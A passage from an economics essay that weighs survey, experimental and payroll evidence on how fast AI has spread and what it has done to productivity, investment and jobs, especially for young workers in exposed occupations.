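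Survey results also depend on who answers. About a tenth of Census respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI. Executives should know more, but Allen suggests that they may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Bonney and colleagues found that firms where staff use AI for work tasks account for 41% of employment. In the tracker, about 41% of individual workers used AI at the same time. Both figures can be right only if practically everyone at those firms uses AI and nobody elsewhere does. Probably the Bureau's respondents miss some of their staff's AI use, and the tracker's respondents use AI somewhat more than typical workers.

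The 24% is a fair estimate of the share of businesses that regard AI as part of how they operate, but it probably underestimates the share where someone uses it. The 69% probably includes a lot of occasional use, since the executives themselves averaged 1.5 hours of use a week.

The surveys agree much more closely on AI's effects. In *Firm Data on AI*, more than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment at their firms over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, gives the Census answers for the winter of 2025–26, in which 95.7% reported no change in employment because of AI, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease.

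Executives expect somewhat larger effects over the next three years. On average they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25%, or about 0.75% a year, which is well under half of the 1.8 points a year that Crafts attributes to computers in the late 1990s. Employees in the American survey instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms, by 0.5%. Executives probably know more than employees about their firms' hiring plans, but they have no special knowledge of what AI systems will be able to do by 2029.

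### AI, the computer and the internet on one clock

To address the problem of when to start measuring adoption, Esposito and Zhang divide the early life of each technology into three stages: a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. For computers, these are the microprocessor (1971), the first mass-market personal computers (1977) and the IBM PC (1981). For AI, they are AlexNet (November 2012), the image-recognition program that made neural networks the dominant approach; GPT-2 (February 2019), OpenAI's text generator; and ChatGPT (November 2022).

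The Census Bureau asked employed adults whether they used a computer at work, and 25% did in 1984, 37% in 1989 and 46% in 1993. Generative AI reached 45% in the second quarter of 2026. The time each took to reach roughly the same level is:

| Clock starts at | Computers | AI | AI faster by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 22 years | 13.5 years | 1.6 |
| First usable product | 16 years | 7 years | 2.3 |
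| Mass standard | 12 years | 3.5 years | 3.4 |

AI is faster than computers on every row, but the choice of start date can double its lead. People who want to stress the break tend to start from ChatGPT, and the tracker's statement that AI took a third of the time is close to the bottom row. The middle row is the weakest comparison, because people could buy a 1977 computer and do their accounts on it, whereas hardly anyone had a practical use for GPT-2.

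The result also depends on the survey date. If August's 40.5% is right, AI should be compared with computers when they passed that level, which was around 1990 or 1991 on a straight line between the surveys. The factor then falls to between about 1.4 and 2.6. In a mid-2025 draft, Bick, Blandin and Deming measured both technologies from their first mass-market product and found that AI had spread at work only as fast as the PC. Their AI data came from late 2024, two years after ChatGPT, and the earliest computer figure was for 1984, three years after the IBM PC. AI use then rose 12 points in under two years, while computer use had taken five years to rise from 25% to 37%.

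AI has not clearly spread faster than the internet did. The share of workers using the internet at work was 16% in 1997, 26% in 2000 and 42% in 2001, six years after the internet opened to commerce. AI use at work reached 45% seven years after GPT-2. At home, 39 to 45% of adults were using generative AI five or six years after GPT-2, about the same as the share of households with internet access after five years. Computers took 22 years to reach that share of homes and electricity took 26. The internet figures may also have measurement problems (a rise of 16 points in one year is suspicious), but they suggest that AI is a fast-spreading technology like the internet, not an exceptional case.

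These comparisons also count light and heavy users alike. A worker who used a computer in 1993 might well have sat at it for most of the day. If AI users work as many hours as everyone else, the August figures imply that they spend about 13% of their working hours using it, or roughly five hours in a forty-hour week.

### Widespread but shallow

The same American team has tried to measure depth by asking about individual tasks. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. The standard US government list of work activities has about 2,000 entries, too many to read out, so the survey first asked each person's occupation and then showed them the ten most important tasks for that occupation. Respondents picked the tasks they performed, and then the ones AI helped with.

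Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls current use "widespread but shallow". According to a summary of the paper, more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have more than half. Fewer than 3% of tasks have a majority of the people who perform them using AI, and that share does not exceed 70% for any task. Even among computer and information research scientists, 87.3% of whom use AI, different people use it for different parts of the job.

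The type of work alone doesn't seem to determine who uses AI. Economists often rank occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Depending on the ranking, exposure accounts for between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations. Some predictions are far off. The predicted rate of AI use among medical secretaries is 61%, but the actual rate is 16.8%, probably because they handle confidential records. Nearly half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, roughly double the prediction.

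Experience seems to matter more. People who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, and the researchers take this as a sign that learning to use it takes effort but later helps with other tasks. If so, use should grow even if the technology doesn't improve further. But keen people start earlier, and they would probably use AI for more tasks even if practice taught them nothing. Following the same workers over time would help to separate the effect of practice from that of keenness.

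The ten most common tasks account for 46 to 61% of AI use in chat records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but only 22% in the survey. Bick and colleagues argue that the chat records exaggerate the concentration because software sorts the chats into tasks without knowing the user's job. For example, the software classifies more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this task. A lawyer editing a contract should be counted under drafting legal documents instead.

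Firms also use AI shallowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. Sales and marketing is the most common function. Two-thirds of the firms that use AI use it only to assist with tasks, not to take them over.

There is some evidence that AI is changing work more deeply than by helping people draft emails. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed Americans from a panel that Ipsos recruits by sampling home addresses. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports that a fifth said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was data analysis, at 7.1%. The one-fifth figure is a share of workers, so it doesn't show what share of all work, or of delegated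 work, has moved to AI.

Hours of use will also become a worse measure of depth as AI agents spread. A programmer who spends ten minutes briefing an agent that then works alone for three hours has used AI for ten minutes by this measure. Employers could hand over a lot of work to agents before the 5.3% figure changed much.

### Differences between countries, and the head start

For most of the world the best available evidence is company data. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, examined a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means that a country uses Claude exactly as much as its size would suggest:

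| Country | Score |
|---|---|
| Israel | 7 |
| Singapore | 4.57 |
| Australia | 4.10 |
| South Korea | 3.73 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

Use of Claude rises strongly with a country's income. The mix of uses also changes, with coding making up over half of use in India against about a third worldwide. These figures cover only Claude, so a country that prefers ChatGPT or a local model will appear to use less AI than it does. Still, the 35-fold gap between Israel and Nigeria is too large for brand preference to explain fully. Claude reached more than 150 countries within a couple of years, so, as with earlier technologies, countries differ more in how much they use it than in when they got access.

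Supporters of the continuity view respond to the figures on speed by arguing that AI spread quickly only because phones, cloud services and the internet were already in place. Appel and colleagues, who call AI's adoption speed unprecedented, also give existing digital infrastructure as one of the reasons. I think this argument is right about the cause, but AI still spread quickly. Forecasts of how soon the next AI product will reach people should assume the same infrastructure is in place.

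AI's fast uptake is weaker evidence that it differs in kind from earlier technologies because it runs on equipment people already had. The internet also spread over existing equipment, since close to half of American workers were using a computer at work before the internet opened to commerce, and it spread about as fast as AI has. A technology that needs no new wiring in the user's building will usually spread faster than one that does, and the need for new wiring was much of what slowed the adoption of electric motors.

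The head start from existing phones, networks and cloud services also covers only the first step, which is access to AI. Receptionists generally have a screen and an internet connection, but 7.6% of them use AI at work, so a missing network isn't what holds back the rest. For companies, Appel and colleagues point to the cost of gathering scattered information into a form that a model can use. Phones and cloud services don't do that work, and each firm has to pay for it separately.

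## Experiments and accounts of the investment AI needs before it pays

Firms that adopt AI spend money gathering their scattered information and working out which jobs to give it and who is responsible for the results. National statistics count hardly any of this spending as investment. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that this omission causes official figures to understate productivity growth in the early years of a general-purpose technology and overstate it later.

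### How a redesign can look like a slump

Take a firm that produces 100 a year. For one year it moves some staff off their usual work to redesign the business around AI. Output falls to 90 while they do this and rises to 115 once the new system is running. Statisticians count only what the firm sells, so the official record differs from a fuller one:

| | Before | Redesign year | After |
|---|---|---|---|
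| Output the statistics count | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Value of the redesign, at cost | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Output with the redesign counted | 100 | 100 | 115 |
| Official growth | – | −10% | +28% |
| Growth with the redesign counted | – | 0% | +15% |

The official figures show productivity collapsing and then booming, but the staff were as productive in the redesign year as before. Part of their output that year was a better-organised firm, which the figures leave out because no customer paid for it.

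Even 15% slightly overstates the growth in total factor productivity. The redesign is an asset, like a machine, so the firm has to earn enough from it to replace it and give investors a return. If it lasts five years and investors want 10% a year, it must bring in about 3 a year, 2 for replacement and 1 for the return. So about 12 of the extra 15 is growth in total factor productivity.

For a whole economy, the error is roughly

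measured productivity growth − true productivity growth ≈ s_U · g_U − i · g_I

U is the stock of uncounted assets, such as redesigned workflows and trained staff. It grows at rate g_U and earns a share s_U of income. I is yearly spending on new assets of this kind, which grows at rate g_I and makes up a share i of output. When firms start to reorganise, spending grows fast but the stock is still tiny, so the second term dominates and the official figures are too low. Later, spending levels off while the stock keeps growing, and the figures are too high. If both grew steadily at the same rate, the two errors would largely cancel, so the J-curve appears only if firms reorganise in a burst.

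Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock market values to estimate the uncounted assets. If investors pay more for a firm than its buildings and machines are worth, the firm presumably owns something that the accounts leave out. The method depends on investors valuing firms accurately. It put American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% above the official measure, with the clearest effects coming from software.

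According to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since the launch of ChatGPT. Their value more than tripled while the rest of the market rose by about half. The theory that AI needs investment before it pays is mainly about assets at firms that *use* the technology, whereas these seven are involved in building data centres. Their share prices probably reflect expected sales of chips and computing far more than redesigned workflows.

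Brynjolfsson is still optimistic, telling Wells (2026) in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* that "we're creating the potential to have massive productivity gains." But almost any disappointing number can be explained away with the J-curve, so evidence that AI raises output has to come from elsewhere, and experiments on workers are the obvious source.

### What workers gain in experiments

One field study followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Problems solved per hour rose by about 14%. Frey, who cites the study, notes that novices gained much more than the average and the most experienced agents gained little. The tool in effect passed the habits of good agents on to new ones. The work was also standardised enough that an agent could quickly tell whether a suggestion was suitable.

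Software developers have had similar results with simple tools. Cui and colleagues combined three randomised trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with an assistant that suggested the next lines of code completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained most. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, cites both studies as evidence that experiments consistently find gains.

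In 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, randomly allowing or barring AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, and much of their time went on writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing and correcting its output. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still thought it had made them 20% faster.

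The trial used tools from early 2025, and its headline number is out of date. When METR repeated it with later tools, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. Many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the follow-up missed some of the work where AI helps most and probably understated the gain.

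People may keep misjudging how AI affects their work even if the slowdown disappears. Sixteen skilled people misjudged the effect on their own work by nearly 40 percentage points. Harvard's tracker asks workers to estimate the time AI saves them, so its figure of 2.1% of all working hours relies on the same kind of judgement.

### Why a faster task need not mean a more productive firm

Soto and colleagues point out that a 10% improvement on a task need not bring a proportional gain for the firm. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a task takes up a share s of someone's working time and AI makes it k times as fast, output per hour rises by a factor of

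1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If a task takes a fifth of the week and becomes 10% faster, s is 0.2, k is 1.1, and the gain is 1.9%. Even if AI did the task instantly, the gain would be only 25%, because the other four-fifths of the week's work would take as long as before.

The formula also assumes that the firm can use the extra output. Often it can't, because of a weak link, which is an essential task that stays slow when other tasks speed up. If a software team can get only ten changes a week through security review, it can't release more than ten a week, however fast it writes them.

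The same reasoning puts a rough limit on the national effect. If the tracker is right about the time saved, and workers turned every saved hour into extra output, national output per hour would be about 2.1% higher than without AI. That is a little under 0.6 percentage points a year over the nearly four years since the launch of ChatGPT. The real contribution is probably smaller, because people also spend saved time on longer breaks or on polishing work that was already fine. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out new products and any work that agents do unsupervised.

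*AI in Science* (September 2026), a study by Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, against about 25% who said it had shrunk. The weak link had moved to testing, which had not kept pace as reading and thinking up ideas became faster. These are again people's estimates of their own work, and two of the organisations behind the survey sell or develop AI. The growing backlog is more believable than the seven hours, though, because a company selling AI would not hope for that answer.

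### Frey's argument about checking

Frey thinks the weak link will very often be checking AI's output, and calls this burden a "verification tax". A lawyer might need ten hours to write a motion alone, or one hour to prompt AI for a draft. If checking the draft then takes four hours, the lawyer saves five, but if it takes nine, the lawyer saves nothing.

Earlier digital tools largely avoided this problem, according to Frey. A spreadsheet could spread a bad input through a whole budget, but its arithmetic was still correct. A search engine could return a useless page, but the page existed. AI makes errors that look like good work, so the person checking needs the expertise that the tool was meant to replace. Frey's example is an emergency motion that the prestigious Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a Manhattan bankruptcy court in 2026. The motion contained invented citations,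 which the firm's own review missed and opposing lawyers caught.

Mistakes by AI agents can do more harm than mistakes by chatbots, because an agent can move money or delete a database before anyone checks its work. If firms hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts because AI writes the first draft, they will eventually have fewer people able to check those drafts.

This seems right about law and medicine, but it is less convincing as a forecast for the whole economy. Law partners reviewed associates' motions long before AI, so only the extra checking counts as a tax. Checking also takes little effort wherever a machine can do it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. OpenAI's agents found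 that solution, and because a computer can check the proof, mathematicians did not have to take the agents' reasoning on trust. Much programming is like this to a lesser degree, since tests catch many mistakes.

Frey's main experimental evidence that checking AI's work can take enough effort to wipe out the gain is the first METR trial, but the follow-up with newer tools points the other way. Frey's prediction that gains will be small in work where errors are expensive and hard to see is still sensible. Frey adds that courts, insurers and compliance departments will have to write new rules before firms can trust agents with such work, and that they will do so more slowly than new models are released.

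### What the national accounts show

AI's clearest effect on the American economy so far has been on construction and equipment. Plans for new data centres passed $1 trillion in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. These figures come from a paper by Carollo and colleagues, as summarised by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026). In the paper's middle scenario, spending passes an annual rate of $880 billion by the end of 2027, more than 2% of GDP.

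In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) puts the cost of a data-centre campus that draws one gigawatt of power at about $41 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment. He projects that American developers will spend about $10.3 trillion over eight years, or 3.63% of GDP a year, if they complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and start on more. That would be a bigger boom, relative to the economy, than canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications. Money is already getting harder to find. The combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet should exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than their combined cash flow from operations for the first time, so developers increasingly rely on leases and private credit.

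AI investment has added less to American GDP than its size suggests. Furman estimates that data centres, computers and communications equipment now absorb about 2.5% of GDP. Much of that spending would have happened anyway, and the excess over the 2015–2022 trend is 1.3% of GDP. When Furman put this excess into the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy, it raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because about 1 percentage point of the 1.3 went on imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output. The staff paper puts the import share lower, at about half. Revised accounts for the third quarter of 2026 fit the higher share better. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from growth as AI-related investment added.

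Economists at the St. Louis Fed, Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, count data centres among the complementary investments that AI will need. Data centres are the counterpart of power stations, whereas the long delay with electricity came from rebuilding the factories that used the power. The J-curve concerns this spending by the users of a technology, which the national accounts mostly miss, so a trillion dollars of data-centre plans is no evidence that ordinary firms have started on it. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has slipped from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

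A payoff from AI investment would eventually appear in productivity. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), which reports the first official release. Quarterly figures are volatile, however, and the rise over the full year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years. Together, the two figures imply that productivity grew at an annual rate of only about 1.6% in the previous three quarters. The yearly figure is also well below the growth of roughly 3% a year during the computer surge of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

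Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think most of the increase came before generative AI spread. They judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far, but expect the effect to become large and lasting. Frey cites a San Francisco Fed measure of productivity that excludes gains from running people and machines harder. It rose only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025.

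Soto and colleagues run a sharper test, comparing productivity across industries grouped by exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in information, finance and professional services than in construction or hospitality. But the trends in all three exposure groups have stayed much the same over time, and if AI were causing the faster growth, the difference in growth rates should have widened. The test is limited because statisticians often infer the output of service firms from revenue. If AI makes legal advice cheaper and a law firm passes the saving on to clients, the firm's measured output can fall even when it does more work.

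### Whether AI can do its own reorganising

The break view has a good answer to much of this, which is that AI can do some of the complementary investment itself. An AI agent can read a firm's old code, write the software that connects its order system to its accounts, and draft a new procedure for refunds, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Much of the cost of these investments is staff time spent on the kind of work AI does well. If agents did four-fifths of the redesign in the example firm, output would dip to 98 instead of 90. A cheaper redesign would also be worth attempting more often. Each improvement in the models would then shorten the kind of delay that held back motors and computers.

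Furman's own article is a small example of this already happening. Furman used Claude Code to work with the Federal Reserve's model, which has 284 equations and is published as program code. A public simulator accompanies the article. Not long ago, this would probably have taken a research assistant weeks. But the Fed had documented the model, and Furman knew what to ask and what a sensible answer looked like. Many firms have never written down how they handle refunds, and the person who knows may be away.

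AI companies are the most favourable case, since Carollo and colleagues note that AI coding tools now speed up AI research. Their staff understand the tools, and most of their work is in code, which is easy to test. An insurer with four claims systems from four mergers is in a different position. Soto and colleagues treat the work of fitting AI into a firm's own systems as a fixed cost that is often high and that nobody can observe directly, so neither side of the debate can yet show how fast it is falling.

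*The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports a large early dip at firms that adopt AI, which suggests that agents were not yet making reorganisation cheap. The study links the quarterly filings of 809 American financial institutions between 2018 and 2025 to regulatory data, and counts a bank as an AI adopter if its filings mention generative AI. Adopters were strong performers in general, but after the release of ChatGPT their return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' money) fell by 4.28 percentage points relative to similar banks, which Kikuchi attributes to the cost of integrating AI. Smaller banks lost 5.17 points and larger ones 1.29.

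The size of that fall is hard to believe. American banks typically earn around 10 to 12% on equity, so generative AI would have had to wipe out more than a third of their profits, mostly at banks too small to be spending that much on it. The fall more likely reflects other events at the time. ChatGPT arrived during the steepest rise in interest rates in decades, a few months before several regional banks failed. Banks that mention AI in a filing may also not be using it, and profit is not a direct measure of productivity. The study is therefore weak evidence that the dip is large. Its pattern by bank size is more plausible, since a big bank can spread the fixed cost over more business.

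Adoption figures in the Federal Reserve staff paper may reflect the same obstacle. According to 金融界's summary, large firms and young firms are more likely to use AI. Large firms can afford the fixed cost, and young firms have fewer old procedures to replace. Young firms are also more often technology companies, which explains part of the difference. The researchers think wide productivity gains may require firms to build AI into their core production and spend on training and management, not just buy the tools.

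Agents can also do little about two other complements, managerial authority and physical infrastructure. An agent can draft a plan to merge two departments, but a manager has to choose it and persuade the staff. That can be hard, as it was for the medical-products maker that had to move its new machines away from its old workers. Delivery times for some of the gas turbines that power data centres have grown from two years to more than five, according to the staff paper, and new sites wait in line for a grid connection.

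The claim is easiest to test at small firms. They lack the programmers and consultants that large firms use to fit new technology into old systems, and agents are best at the work these people do. If agents supply the missing complements, small firms should start to catch up with large ones, first in AI adoption and then in productivity. In the Census Bureau's 2026 figures, the largest firms were still about twice as likely as the smallest to use AI.

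## Wage and job records of who gains and who loses

In the first industrial revolution, workers waited decades for their share of the productivity gains. The economic historian Robert Allen called the delay "Engels' pause" in a 2009 article, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory towns in 1845. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

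Allen thinks the pause in wage growth was part of how Britain industrialised. New machines made capital more profitable, so its owners received a growing share of national income. They saved more than workers did, and their savings paid for more mills and equipment. Wages began to keep pace with output only after the stock of capital had caught up with the new methods.

Other historians dispute both the wage figures and the explanation for them. Gregory Clark found from building workers' pay that real wages rose strongly from early in the nineteenth century. Allen replied that Clark's price index understated the cost of living. Crafts challenged the explanation in 2022, arguing that cloth was getting cheaper relative to food, so a mill could spend a steady share of its revenue on wages that still bought workers little more. On Crafts's figures, labour's share of national income hardly changed,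 and slow productivity growth held wages back.

If Crafts is right, Engels' pause is a poor precedent for machines taking income away from labour. On Allen's figures, though, the buying power of workers' pay rose very little for two generations. Steam can't have been the main cause, since it added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830. The pause also overlapped with the spread of textile machinery, fast population growth and the wars with France, so its length is weak evidence of how long a similar delay would last with AI.

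### Displacement and reinstatement

Spinning machines made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, and for a while British hand weavers had more work than they could handle. Then factories adopted mechanised looms, and weavers' wages and employment fell sharply (Tawil, 2026, *The AI Labor Debate*).

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo gave economists a standard way to describe such changes in their 2019 article *Automation and New Tasks*. Displacement happens when machines take over tasks that people used to do. Reinstatement happens when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. In the simplest version of their model, production needs a range of tasks running from N − 1 to N. Machines do the tasks below a cut-off, I, and people do the rest. If firms spend the same amount on every task, then

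labour share = N − I

Automation raises I and lowers labour's share of income. New tasks raise N and replace the oldest tasks, and labour's share recovers. Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.4, so workers receive 60% of income. If machines take over another 5% of the tasks, workers receive 55%. Their total pay still rises if output grows by more than about 9%, since 0.55 × 1.09 is roughly 0.60. Tawil gives self-service checkout as an example of a technology that would probably fail this test. One employee watches over four machines that replaced four cashiers, which saves the shop wages, but customers don't buy many more groceries.

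Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that in the United States between 1947 and 1987, displacement lowered the demand for labour by 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.47%, so the two nearly cancelled out. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement lowered demand by 0.70% a year and reinstatement raised it by only 0.35%. They inferred these figures from shifts in labour's share within industries, so the estimates can also include the effects of anything else that moved the share, such as offshoring.

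Workers in middle-paid jobs lost the most in the computer era. Computers follow explicit rules, which suits them to routine work such as bookkeeping and operating machines. According to a 2015 article by the economist David Autor, the share of American workers in sales, office, craft and repair, or factory jobs fell from 60% in 1979 to 46% in 2012. Employment grew instead in well-paid professional work and low-paid services such as cleaning and personal care.

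New job titles are evidence of reinstatement. Autor and colleagues compared eight decades of census job lists and found that about 60% of American employment in 2018, and 74% of professional employment, was in titles that did not exist in 1940. A new title does not always mean a new occupation, however, and the 60% accumulated over 78 years. New work after 1980 was mostly professional, so the people who got the new jobs were often not those who had lost the old ones.

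The pace of reinstatement is harder to measure. In Autor's data, which Esposito and Zhang reanalysed, job titles added during the previous decade rose from 3.8% of work in 1990 to 11.4% in 2000. Jeffrey Lin's similar measure, built from different lists, fell from 8.2% to 4.4% over the same period. These conflicting trends make it hard to find a reliable normal rate for judging whether AI is creating new work unusually fast or slowly.

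### Young workers in exposed occupations

Most of the argument about AI and jobs concerns one American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

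Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms rose by about 6%. The shortfall among young workers comes from firms hiring fewer of them, since those already in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used chat records from Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly use it as an aid. Young people's employment fell in the first group but not clearly in the second. One possible reason young workers fare worse than older ones is that AI reproduces the textbook knowledge new graduates bring, but is worse at replacing what people learn on the job.

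The weakest point in the study is education. The researchers compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then repeated the comparison while holding other features of the occupations fixed:

| What the comparison holds fixed | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
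| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

As a rule of thumb, an estimate is unlikely to be due to chance if it is at least about twice its standard error. The estimates in the first three rows easily meet that threshold, but those in the last two don't. This could mean that young graduates had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. It could also mean that AI hits occupations that need degrees hardest, in which case holding education fixed removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

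A general hiring freeze is another possible cause, as American firms have cut hiring for all ages since 2022. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, and a freeze would first reduce the number of workers that age in those occupations. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revised study, attributes this difference mainly to education, health care and public administration.

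Unemployment figures don't show the problem either. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but aren't looking for one made the rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

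The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a graduate who fails to become an analyst and works in a shop still counts as employed. In the ADP sample, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2% overall, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses in more exposed ones. Graduates who take these less exposed jobs avoid unemployment, but they may earn less and miss a start in the career they trained for.

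AI has likely reduced some entry-level hiring, but the 19% figure probably overstates its effect. Carollo and colleagues also see signs of an effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and they expect most of the change still to come.

### What happens at firms that adopt AI

Studies based on exposure treat an accountant at a firm without AI the same as one at a firm that uses it heavily. Researchers in Denmark can tell them apart by linking surveys of AI use to wage and employment records for the whole country. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveying about 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations. They found no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours. The first version ruled out effects larger than 1%, while Esposito and Zhang cite a later figure of 2%, two years after adoption.

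A newer Danish study, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), found a large effect on employment at firms that first used AI in 2023. Relative to non-adopters, their employment was 6% below its previous trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay people off. At adopting firms, employment was 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below in others. Wages did not respond to adoption.

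Part of the disagreement comes from timing, since the gap nearly doubled after the two-year mark and Humlum and Vestergaard's surveys date from 2023 and 2024. The studies also measure different outcomes. Humlum and Vestergaard chiefly studied earnings and hours, which may not change at all for existing staff if a firm stops recruiting.

The newer result also has a weakness, because small firms may well adopt new software during growth spurts, which fade. Such a firm would fall behind its earlier trend even if AI had no effect. That would also explain why the measured effect appears only in small firms.

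Simpler comparisons suggest the opposite. *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)* (Hale, 2026) describes research in which firms that used AI heavily increased employment by about 10% in their first two years. But firms that are doing well can more easily afford AI, so growth may have led to adoption. Comparing each firm with its own past, as the Danish method does, handles this problem better than comparing heavy users with light ones.

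The hiring slowdown at Danish firms that adopted AI was strongest among younger and more educated workers, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), but Danish employment as a whole showed no clear effect. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Denmark's central bank, thinks people who would have joined those firms found jobs elsewhere. In Germany, *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from the ifo Institute in Munich, also reports falling employment among career starters in occupations exposed to AI but stable employment overall.

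Three countries have similar results for young workers, but firm size complicates the comparison. ADP's sample has few very small firms and too many large ones. The American gap is wider in that sample than in national surveys, but it should be narrower there than in the whole economy if AI worked the same way in the United States and Denmark. Either large American firms behave differently from large Danish ones, or part of the American gap has another cause.

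All three countries are rich. Workers elsewhere may feel the effects of AI even where few people use it, because countries such as India sell programming and call-centre work to customers who use it.

### Missing white-collar jobs

In a report, the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour research group, and RAISE US tried to count the jobs that firms never created. According to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present. On that trend there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual 31.9 million or so. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

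More than half of the missing jobs are therefore growth that the trend line projected but that never happened. The line, drawn from 2005 to 2019, also doesn't account for the pandemic, when firms hired huge numbers of office staff and later stopped. The researchers list this hiring surge and its end, along with higher interest rates, as possible causes of the decline. The timing also weighs against AI as the original cause, because the decline began five months after ChatGPT appeared, when very few businesses were using AI.

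The report's evidence on job adverts is more specific to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of adverts was 3 to 8% below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. A fall of that size is compatible with an AI effect much smaller than 1.5 million jobs.

### Why job losses can come before job creation

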